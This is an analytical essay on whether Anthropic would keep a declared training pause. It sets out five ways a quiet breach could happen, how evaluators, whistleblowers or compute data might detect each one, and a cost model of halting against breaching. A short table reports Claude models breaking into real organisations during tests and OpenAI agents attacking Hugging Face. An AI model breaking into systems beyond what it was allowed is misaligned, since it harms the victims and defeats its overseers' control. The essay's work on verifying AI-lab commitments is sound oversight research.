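The summer pauses came fairly close to this by accident. Anthropic and OpenAI interrupted reinforcement learning within a few weeks of each other, so neither gained much time. Trouble with its agents also slowed OpenAI in the autumn, and Dearnaley estimated that it lost about as much time as Anthropic is giving up now. If he is right, the six-week delay roughly preserves Anthropic's position against OpenAI. OpenAI published a statement calling for limits on superintelligence on the day of Amodei's essay, but Tech Trenches points out that it contained no numerical threshold or timeline, so it doesn't reduce what Anthropic loses by delaying.

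Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. Coding is a large part of Anthropic's business, so even one rival that kept releasing models during a halt could take some of its best customers.

A pause that covered only American companies would also let Chinese companies keep catching up. Amodei puts the best Chinese models six to 12 months behind, so the closest of them might catch up during a six-month pause. Chinese models are often cheap, and customers have already started moving simpler work to cheaper models. If cheap Chinese models became as good as Claude, Anthropic would have to cut prices or lose harder work to them as well.

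## How outsiders could detect a quiet breach

Anthropic could avoid most of the downsides of a pause by announcing one and secretly carrying on. It would then lose trust only if an outsider found out. How likely that is depends on how it broke the commitment, because a training run started too early leaves different evidence from an overly generous safety assessment.

### Five kinds of breach

The most blatant breach would be to train during a declared delay, for example by starting the January run in December.

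Anthropic could also label a large run as small-scale research, which it still allows during the delay.

Anthropic could judge inadequate safeguards adequate. If its leaders privately thought the security work was unfinished but approved the January run, they would break their word without violating any rule that outsiders could see.

Softening a threshold in a revised policy is less clearly a quiet breach, since Anthropic has to publish the new text. It becomes one if Anthropic applies the softer version before publishing it. Publishing the change without drawing attention to it is still an open revision, but outsiders find it about as hard to notice as a quiet breach.

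Finally, Anthropic could interpret an exemption for safety work too broadly. It must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, except for work on safety, alignment or security. On day three, an engineer might use the new model to fix a flaw in the training software and record this as security work, even though the fix also makes the next training run faster.

The times in this table are rough estimates.

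| Breach | Trace it leaves | Who could see it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training during a declared delay | Computing schedules and run logs; later, a model that comes out early | Many staff and the evaluators inside Anthropic; others only at release | Days inside, several months outside |
| Labelling a large run as small-scale research | The computing power that the run used | Staff on the run; evaluators who ask about its size | Weeks inside, perhaps never outside |
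| Judging inadequate safeguards adequate | A risk assessment whose evidence doesn't support its conclusion | Staff and evaluators; to some extent, readers of the Risk Report | Two or three months after the report |
| Softening a threshold | A difference between two published texts | Anyone who compares them | The same day in principle, often months in practice |
| Using the safety exemption too broadly | Records of what staff asked the new model to do | Staff; evaluators who sample the records | Perhaps never |

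### Release dates, system cards and policy texts

A model's release date might expose an early start, but only if the model came out extremely early. Suppose pre-training takes three months, and later training and testing take two. A run that began on 15 January would produce a finished model in mid-June, and one that began on 15 December would finish in mid-May. Outsiders don't know how long either stage should take, so they couldn't tell an early start from a smooth run.

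The system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and safeguards, wouldn't help outsiders much in working out when training began. Companies often state when a model's training data ends, but they can collect the data long before they use it. A model whose data ends in November 2026 could have started training that December or the following March.

In August Anthropic disclosed that it had built Model 2 for internal use only. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, quotes a passage describing it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Model 2 and two later unreleased models, whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October. The dates come from a report that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, published on 5 November. So outsiders can learn about unreleased models within a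 few months, but in this case they depended on an evaluator that Anthropic had given access. The dates also show when training ended, while someone checking a delay needs to know when training began.

System cards are more useful for judging whether Anthropic is near its threshold for automated research, which depends partly on whether progress has doubled in speed. But they still lag behind Anthropic's internal progress. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7. METR estimated 1.9 after including models that Anthropic hadn't released.

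Changes to the policy itself are the easiest to catch. When Obsolete found in May 2025 that the promise to define ASL-4 had lapsed, the reporter needed only the 2023 policy and the current one, both public. The same article reported a possible second lapse. Anthropic's general counsel had told TIME that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would choose three of the company's five directors by November 2024, but six months later Anthropic's website listed only four directors. Anybody could have made these comparisons in an afternoon, but it took a reporter who remembered the old promises and had a reason to look.

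### What reviewers found in the Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports show some of the reasoning behind its safety judgements, so an expert can check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. METR has done this for the sections on automated research, with access to some private material.

In May METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report for counting a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the reviewers had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A reader with only the published report would probably not have found the miscounted answer.

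The August report is a better test because METR could compare its public and private versions. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

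METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

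Anthropic's best estimate was below two, so its public sentence wasn't false. But Anthropic left out its doubts about the number that matters most for its policy. A company that wanted to judge its own safeguards generously could do the same, and each sentence it published would be defensible. METR's criticism appeared within three months, but only because Anthropic had given it the private version.

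### METR's review of autumn 2026

METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. No outsider is known to have examined Anthropic's training more closely. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the dates as 12 August to 29 October.

According to passages reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements of progress in pre-training, and how much computing power Anthropic used for different kinds of training. It also received staff numbers, internal surveys and figures for spending on AI agents, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive subjects, and Anthropic refused to provide information in a few cases.

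METR first measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The researchers were confident that the cause was not simply a faster increase in Anthropic's training compute. Interviews and surveys pointed to AI assistance instead. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

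METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current speedup to AI. It found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the review.

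The estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. It could be too low if automating research has begun to speed up further automation. The METR team disagreed internally. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, attributes the doubling estimate to most but not all of the project's staff.

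Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it, which they did. METR had submitted about 100 pages, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it admitted that readers would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

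Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The argument is reasonable, but a company with something to hide could also use it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he also signs off on its training runs.

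METR saw measurements of Anthropic's pre-training and computing use, the kind of data that would expose a secret training run, though it wasn't checking whether Anthropic had kept a promise to pause. If Anthropic had been hiding a large run in September, METR would have had a good chance of noticing.

METR would have had much less chance of proving that Anthropic had misjudged a threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the report and the RSP, Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But the plausible speedup ranges from 1.3x to 3x, and the threshold is 2x. Even with 11 weeks of access, METR couldn't say for certain whether Anthropic had crossed it, so Anthropic could choose the more convenient answer without obviously lying.

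Congress might be able to see the redacted material by subpoenaing Anthropic for the full report. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested this, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea on his blog. The new Democratic committee chairs could try it from January.

### What the embedded evaluators can see and publish

METR now has a more permanent position inside Anthropic, on better terms. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, an arrangement separate from the autumn review.

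Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

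Anthropic says it can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less power. Anthropic is creating three levels of access:

- At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is at this level.
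- At the middle level, it receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may challenge.
- At the highest level, which only METR has reached, it works inside the company with similar publication rights.

METR should be able to look up the start date of a training run, because it isn't customer data, legal advice or model architecture. It might not be able to publish the date, since Anthropic's announcement gives "compute or training information" as an example of what it can't share publicly for commercial reasons. But METR could presumably still publish the conclusion that Anthropic had started early. If Anthropic tried to stop it, METR could announce that it disputed a redaction about the delay, and most readers would guess that Anthropic had started early.

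Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, doubts that the team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, pointing out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. This would make misuse of the safety exemption much harder to detect, because someone would have to read thousands of employees' requests to a new model. It matters much less for detecting an early start, which one person with access to the computing schedule could check for in a morning.

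The evaluators' independence is a harder problem. Anthropic chooses who evaluates it, and before the October announcement Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It would lose its unusual position if Anthropic stopped using it as an evaluator. That risk might make METR cautious about reporting a minor or ambiguous breach, but hiding a clear one would destroy the reputation its work depends on.

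Anthropic's second partner, Accenture, has closer commercial ties to the industry because it helps businesses adopt AI. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments", but admits that nobody has yet set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

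METR has the power to check the November delay but is apparently not required to. Neither METR nor Anthropic seems to have announced that a check is under way.

### Why satellite pictures can't settle it

Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a company has. Epoch AI, a research institute, studies satellite pictures of data centres along with building permits and company announcements. The cooling equipment on a site gives a rough idea of how much heat the chips produce, and therefore how much electricity they can use.

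Observing a data center's roof can help outsiders estimate its computing capacity, but a breach depends on how Anthropic uses that capacity. Anthropic runs its chips as one pool, so it could move a tenth of them from permitted experiments to a forbidden training run without changing anything on the roof, and the electricity bill might hardly change either.

The pattern of electricity use is slightly more informative. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then wait while they exchange results. Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models reported that this could make a data centre's power demand swing by tens of megawatts in an instant. A utility that saw such swings might guess that a big training job was running, but it couldn't tell whether Anthropic was pre-training a new model or further training an old one. Operators are also looking for ways to smooth the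 swings.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that a cloud provider knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and could perhaps distinguish training from everyday use without reading the customer's code. Amazon and Google might therefore suspect it if Anthropic resumed training early on their chips. But they would be unlikely to say anything, because they are major shareholders in Anthropic and owe their customers confidentiality.

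To prove what a data centre had been training, an inspector would need help from the chips themselves. Yonadav Shavit described how this could work in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a full record of its training runs.
3. An inspector takes the fingerprints from a sample of chips and repeats short parts of the recorded training. If the results match the fingerprints, the record is probably honest.
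4. Somebody tracks where all the chips are, so that the developer can't train on hidden ones.

Anthropic does not appear to use anything like this. Until a company does, outsiders can use estimates of its computing power to show that it could have broken a pause, but not that it broke one.

### Filings, employees and reporters

Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, it has to report to shareholders, but it doesn't have to list its training runs. Its first annual report is due by the end of March 2027, more than two months after the delay is supposed to end. Even a detailed figure for computing costs would cover a whole quarter or year and combine many projects.

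Employees are a more promising source of evidence that a run started early, because many would know. Suppose that 100 people know a run has begun and each has a 1% chance of telling a reporter, a regulator or METR within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%.

Employees wouldn't really decide independently whether to talk, because they would hear the same explanation from management and most own shares that could fall if the story came out. But 1% may be too low an estimate of the chance that any one of them talks, since the company recruits people who worry about catastrophe. Coxon worked on pre-training before he resigned in protest, and somebody like him would be well placed to notice an early training run. Anthropic has also made talking easier by inviting METR into the office, where an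 employee can mention an odd training job to an evaluator over lunch without contacting the press.

California's SB 53 protects employees who manage the most serious safety risks if they report that a developer has violated the act or created a catastrophic danger. The US securities regulator can pay a whistleblower 10–30% of the penalties it collects when those penalties exceed $1 million. Both measures help most when an employee believes the company has broken a law, and breaking a voluntary commitment to pause is less obviously illegal than accounting fraud.

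Anthropic's staff can also keep a secret. They could read drafts of the February policy change for at least three months, and no journalist seems to have reported the change before Anthropic announced it. The draft bill that Politico published in October was already circulating in Congress, so it may not have leaked from inside Anthropic.

A mislabelled experiment or an exemption applied too broadly would produce far fewer leaks. An engineer who knows only about her own task may not realise that it breaks a promise, and she may well accept her manager's view that it counts as safety work.

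### How long past disclosures took

The public learned about most earlier problems at AI companies within a few months. The dates of the break-ins come from Anadolu Agency for Anthropic and from OpenAI's technical report for OpenAI.

| Event | How it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to define ASL-4, in October 2024 by its spokesperson's account or March 2025 by its changelog | A reporter compared published texts | Two to seven months |
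| Anthropic miscounts a survey answer in its February 2026 Risk Report | METR reviewed the report | Up to three months |
| Claude models break into three real organisations during tests, from April 2026 | Anthropic found the intrusions in its own logs and disclosed them on 30 July | Up to four months |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July | Three days |
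| Anthropic's public Risk Report understates its speedup, August 2026 | METR compared it with the private version | Up to three months |

The Hugging Face attack became public fastest because its victim noticed it. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An early training run has no such victim, so no outsider would have a reason to investigate.

Anthropic's own intrusions are a more useful comparison. The company found them by going back through its logs, and disclosed them less than four months before its stock market debut. This is good evidence that it sometimes reports bad news about itself. But those intrusions were accidents caused by badly configured tests. Managers who had deliberately started a run early would already know about it and would have more to lose by admitting it.

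These delays also come only from breaches that somebody discovered, so the typical delay is probably longer than it looks in the table.

### Can anyone audit the November delay?

A sceptic could object that nobody else can check the delay, because only Anthropic knows when the run was originally due and when it really starts. Outsiders could not tell if Anthropic had always planned to start in January, and so gave up nothing, or if it actually started in December.

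METR may already know something about the original date. Until 29 October it had access to pre-training data and to forecasts of a future model's performance, and a run planned for November would have been weeks away. It hasn't said whether it saw a schedule. The S-1 makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for the essay, but it doesn't include the old timetable.

The embedded team could easily check the start date if everyone agreed on what counts as starting. Engineers do many trial runs before the main one. Without a limit on the size of trial runs, Anthropic could call a very large run a trial, and METR would have to argue about definitions instead of reporting whether the main run had started.

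Legal liability is of limited help. A company is liable for important false statements in its registration document, the S-1, even if it made them innocently, but courts judge the document as it stood when the share sale went ahead. Starting the run in December, after the listing, therefore wouldn't make the S-1 false, though starting it secretly before the listing might have.

The 30 November essay falls under the general ban on securities fraud, which is harder to enforce. Investors would have to show that Anthropic knowingly or recklessly misled them about something that mattered to them, and that they lost money when the truth came out. If Amodei meant what he wrote and Anthropic changed its mind two weeks later, the statement was true when he made it, and American courts disagree about whether a company must correct such a statement. The share price might not fall, since investors would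 also learn that the next Claude was coming sooner.

SB 53 is a closer fit because it forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But only California's attorney general can enforce this, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter.

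Liability can punish a breach only after somebody has found it. Shareholders who sue for fraud normally can't demand internal documents until a judge decides that their complaint contains enough specific facts, so they would first need a leak or an evaluator's report. The threat of a lawsuit works mainly inside Anthropic, by giving lawyers and executives a personal reason to object to an early start.

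If Anthropic unmistakably started a training run early, the news would probably come out within a year, because many employees would know and METR could confirm it. Outsiders would probably never hear about a run that was just too large to count as "small-scale", or about a loose reading of the safety exemption. If Anthropic judged that its security work was good enough, a review might criticise that judgement a few months later, but hardly anyone could prove that Anthropic had acted in bad faith.

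Anthropic could answer most of the objection without giving up much, by giving METR the original schedule, stating how large a run can be before it counts as pre-training, and letting METR publish a sentence in January confirming that no such run began early. It doesn't appear to have offered this.

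## Whether the losses would exceed the cost of a halt

When a pause falls due, Anthropic can halt, openly revise the commitment, or quietly breach it. A company that cared only about money would choose whichever cost it least. That depends on five quantities:

- C, the cost of halting, which is mostly profit lost because new models arrive late
- B, the goodwill a halt earns among customers, recruits and officials
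- L, the loss if a quiet breach comes out, mostly lost trust but also any fines and lawsuits
- p, the chance that it comes out
- R, the cost of open revision, meaning the trust Anthropic loses by announcing that it has changed its mind

A halt costs C − B, a quiet breach costs p × L on average, and an open revision costs R. On commercial grounds alone, halting is best only if both of these are true:

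C − B < p × L

C − B < R

### Why cheap revision defeats the threat of exposure

Suppose a halt would cost Anthropic $10 billion after counting goodwill, and an exposed breach would cost $40 billion. If outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering it, a breach would cost $20 billion on average, which is more than a halt. But if Anthropic can revise the commitment for $2 billion, it will do that instead. It would still revise the commitment if discovery were certain and exposure cost $400 billion, so better monitoring would stop Anthropic from lying about a pause without making it pause.

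R may well be small, since the February revision did no visible commercial damage. The next revision might do more damage. In February Anthropic gave up a promise that it didn't yet have to keep. Dropping a pause in the week it fell due, because a rival had just released a better model, would look much worse.

The first condition also overstates how much B helps. A company that fakes a pause gets the same goodwill until somebody catches it. B favours a real halt over a fake one only if it depends on something a faker can't produce, such as a statement from METR that no training run began early. B counts in full when a real halt is compared with open revision, because nobody gives a company credit for a pause it has just cancelled.

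### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. The example sets B to zero and starts from quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion growing by 45% a quarter, which is roughly what Anthropic told investors in October, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*.

Without a halt, Anthropic would take in $24.4 billion in the next quarter and $35.3 billion in the one after, or about $59.7 billion in total. If a halt stopped growth for both quarters, it would take in $33.6 billion. The halt would therefore cost about $26.1 billion in revenue. (The final third-quarter figures, which were slightly higher, would add about $1.5 billion.)

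If discovery were certain, a breach would have to cost more than $26.1 billion to deter Anthropic. That is about 44% of the revenue the company would otherwise earn in those two quarters. If the probability of discovery, p, were 0.5, the breach would have to cost about 87% of that revenue. If p were below 0.44, even losing every customer for six months wouldn't be enough to deter Anthropic.

Suppose instead that the halt lasts one quarter and only halves growth, to 22.5%. Revenue is then $20.6 billion instead of $24.4 billion, so the halt costs about $3.8 billion. For a breach to cost more than the halt, it would have to lose Anthropic more than about 16% of the $24.4 billion if it were certain to be discovered, or about 31% if it had a 50% chance of being discovered.

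The milder case is closer to Anthropic's current six-week delay, but probably still overstates the delay's cost. The two-quarter case is also pessimistic, because growth wouldn't stop as soon as training did. The rough estimate for a 26-week halt, based on the value of one new model, was $10 billion. Growth of 45% also may not last. If revenue would otherwise have grown by 20% a quarter, stopping growth for two quarters would cost $10.8 billion.

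### How long the losses last

Anthropic could lose customers for years after a scandal. If its revenue would otherwise have levelled off at $35.3 billion a quarter after the two quarters in the example, it would have earned about $424 billion over the following three years. An exposed breach would then outweigh a $26.1 billion halt if it reduced that revenue by about 6%, or by 12% at p = 0.5. These percentages are far more plausible than 44% and 87%.

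But a halt can also do lasting damage. If Anthropic never caught up and its revenue stayed at $16.8 billion a quarter for those three years, the halt would cost $248 billion. Even if a breach were certain to be discovered, it would then have to cost Anthropic about 59% of three years' revenue to match that loss.

Both extremes are unlikely. Customers who left during a halt could return once Anthropic had a better model, and some who left over a scandal would return too. A bank that left because it no longer believed what Anthropic said about its data would probably take longer to return than one that left for a slightly better coding model, but this is a guess.

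### From revenue to profit

Measuring losses in profit instead of revenue leaves the percentages above unchanged if a dollar of sales lost to a halt reduces profit as much as a dollar lost to a scandal. But the choice matters when the estimate of L comes from share prices, because investors value a company for its profits.

The profit lost with each dollar of revenue depends on which costs Anthropic can cut. It told investors that its gross margin was 85%. Its adjusted operating margin, which also counts research costs, was only 15%, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Using the 15% margin would greatly understate the lost profit, because Anthropic would still have to pay most of its computing bills. If each lost dollar of revenue reduces profit by 66 cents, as in the estimate for a 26-week halt, the two-quarter halt would cost about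 $17 billion in profit and the milder one $2.5 billion.

A planned halt might also save some money, because Anthropic could let some short-term computing contracts lapse while it wasn't training. Short-term contracts cost much more than multi-year ones, according to The Tribune.

Scripps News put Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion at the end of November. If an exposed breach cost it 2.31% of that, the British average for wrongs against customers or investors, the loss, L, would be $30 billion. The two-quarter halt would then cost less than a quiet breach only if p, the chance of discovery, were above 57%. For the milder halt, p would only have to be above 8%. If investors reacted as they did to the British wrongs against outsiders, L would be close to zero and even certain discovery wouldn't deter a breach.

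By the same figures, R, the loss from open revision, would have to exceed 1.3% of Anthropic's market value to make the two-quarter halt worthwhile, but only about 0.2% for the milder one. Nobody knows whether the February revision cost more than 1.3%. Still, concern for its reputation seems much more likely to hold Anthropic to a delay of weeks than to a halt of six months.

These comparisons probably understate C for a long halt. Shareholders would look beyond two quarters of profit. If they thought Anthropic was permanently losing its place at the frontier, they would sell long before the lost profit reached $17 billion.

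### Lost leads and paused rivals

The worked example assumes that Anthropic keeps its existing revenue throughout the halt. Rivals might take some of it, or they might pause as well. The last two rows of this table use invented growth rates to show how much this assumption matters. The percentages compare the loss from a breach with the revenue Anthropic would have earned in the same period without a halt.

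| During the halt | Cost of the halt | Loss needed if p = 1 | Loss needed if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth halves for one quarter | $3.8 billion | 16% | 31% |
| Growth stops for two quarters | $26.1 billion | 44% | 87% |
| Rivals take customers, and revenue falls 10% a quarter for two quarters | $31.0 billion | 52% | 104% |
| Rivals pause too, and revenue still grows 20% a quarter for two quarters | $15.3 billion | 26% | 51% |

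Halting together costs about half as much as halting alone in these two cases. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result with a formal model. Two companies each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Until a disaster happens, each earns profit at the rate

e^(αx − βy)

where x is its own capability and y is its rival's. The model assumes that α is larger than β, so both companies earn more if they advance together. If both develop at full speed, each one's profit grows at the rate α − β. If both stop, profit stays flat, so each gives up α − β. If one stops alone, its profit shrinks at the rate β, so it gives up α.

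In the model, safety research advances at a steady pace. When the more advanced company gets ahead of that research, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is intermediate, they might race or restrain each other, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high enough, mutual racing is no longer stable, even though neither company cares about its reputation or about anyone else.

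The usual estimates of C leave out this reason to halt. If continuing for two quarters carried a 1% chance of destroying a company worth $1.3 trillion, halting would save it $13 billion on average, about 75% of the profit lost in the two-quarter example. But Anthropic saves that money only if halting removes the risk. If a rival at the same level continues and causes the disaster, Anthropic loses its future profits anyway.

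Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. So Anthropic would have to worry about whether it could detect its rivals' hidden breaches, as well as whether outsiders could detect its own. The model is very simplified, with only two companies, free development and a pace of safety research that neither company can change.

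Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, had made a less mathematical version of the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They thought companies were more likely to develop AI responsibly if they trusted one another, shared the gains from cooperation and the losses from racing, and had little to gain by cheating or to lose if others cheated. They also noted that being first may not be worth much, since latecomers can learn from a leader's research and mistakes. If that applies to AI, C is smaller than the table suggests.

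### Which terms people disagree about

People who think a reputation for restraint benefits a company mostly believe that B is large. Amodei compares the pressure from candidates, customers and journalists to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and says people underestimate it because it is decentralised. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, makes a more commercial argument in The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she says, because most businesses don't want unsafe models. But she acknowledges a newer tension over the pace of deployment, which is the one that matters for a pause.

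The best historical example of B is from 2022. Time's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company finished training the first Claude that summer and decided not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but many people in AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety before money. Dario Amodei said he suspected the decision was right, though "not totally clear-cut". By May 2026 Anthropic was worth more than OpenAI, so the loss evidently wasn't permanent. That doesn't prove the goodwill made up for the loss, since Anthropic also built very good models.

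Mowshowitz suspects that rivals may overestimate B because Anthropic's recruits might cite the company's responsible practices mainly to show that they fit its culture.

Others think competition outweighs reputation, meaning that C is large and R is small. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, argues that a fast-growing company will drop any commitment that becomes a disadvantage. It notes that Anthropic promised to pause when it was worth around $4 billion and removed the promise when it was worth $380 billion. The post doesn't claim that the higher valuation caused the change. But a halt that stops growth costs a large company far more than a small one, and the number of people who care about the promise hasn't grown nearly as fast as the company's value.

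He is also a rare example of a customer who says he relied on the pledge. He had recommended Anthropic by name and felt let down when the pledge disappeared. Yet he apparently kept using Claude. In Tech Trenches' later commentary on the November essay, he complains about Opus 4.6 and says he went back to Opus 4.5. If even he stayed, R may be small among customers, although one blogger is weak evidence.

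Some doubts concern p and the timing of L. *Conditional Recall* (2025), citing a 1982 paper by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, notes that reputation works as a commitment only when monitoring is accurate and players are patient. An impatient company gives too little weight to L, because a halt costs it money now, while exposure might come a year later and hurt for several years after that. Companies under heavy commercial pressure are usually impatient. In an interview covered by Fortune (2026), Amodei said Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder.

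People who accept every number above, and agree that a halt could satisfy both conditions, may still think a unilateral halt would be wrong. Anthropic could afford the two-quarter halt in the example. Its cash and short-term investments on 30 September were almost twice the $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months, according to figures in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). But Kaplan and Karnofsky thought that stopping under the old rules would do little good while rivals continued, and Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. OpenAI objects to companies making the decision at all, and argued in June that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

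Their argument does affect B in one case. If Anthropic halted without evidence that convinced outsiders, it might appear to be raising a false alarm. B would then be negative, and officials might take Anthropic's next warning less seriously.

### Why Anthropic might not choose the cheapest option

Anthropic's founders can ignore this comparison. One special share gives the seven of them 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and any four can decide how to use it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, describes the structure as insulating the company from investor pressure. Shareholders who opposed an expensive halt could sell their shares but couldn't outvote the founders who ordered it.

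The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally balance profit against its mission. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company warned investors its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

The founders still have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, worth around $26 billion at the closing price on 30 November. A 1% fall in the price would cost him around $260 million on paper. But the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so he would have kept only a fifth of that money.

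The founders have enough control that shareholders can't easily remove them, either for halting or for breaking the commitment to halt. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1, on his blog thezvi, that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees might therefore have some formal power in a dispute about a pause, in addition to the threat of leaving.

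Askell and colleagues argue that motives other than profit usually push companies towards responsible development and rarely against it. That argument is harder to apply to Anthropic, because its leaders believe the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Someone who believed that could start a training run early to keep a less careful rival from getting ahead, and think of it as serving the mission.

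It's unclear from Anthropic's record whether its leaders would keep a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. After reading the S-1, he expected Anthropic to let in embedded evaluators unilaterally but to slow down only if the whole industry did. But the delay Amodei announced on 30 November didn't depend on anyone else slowing down.
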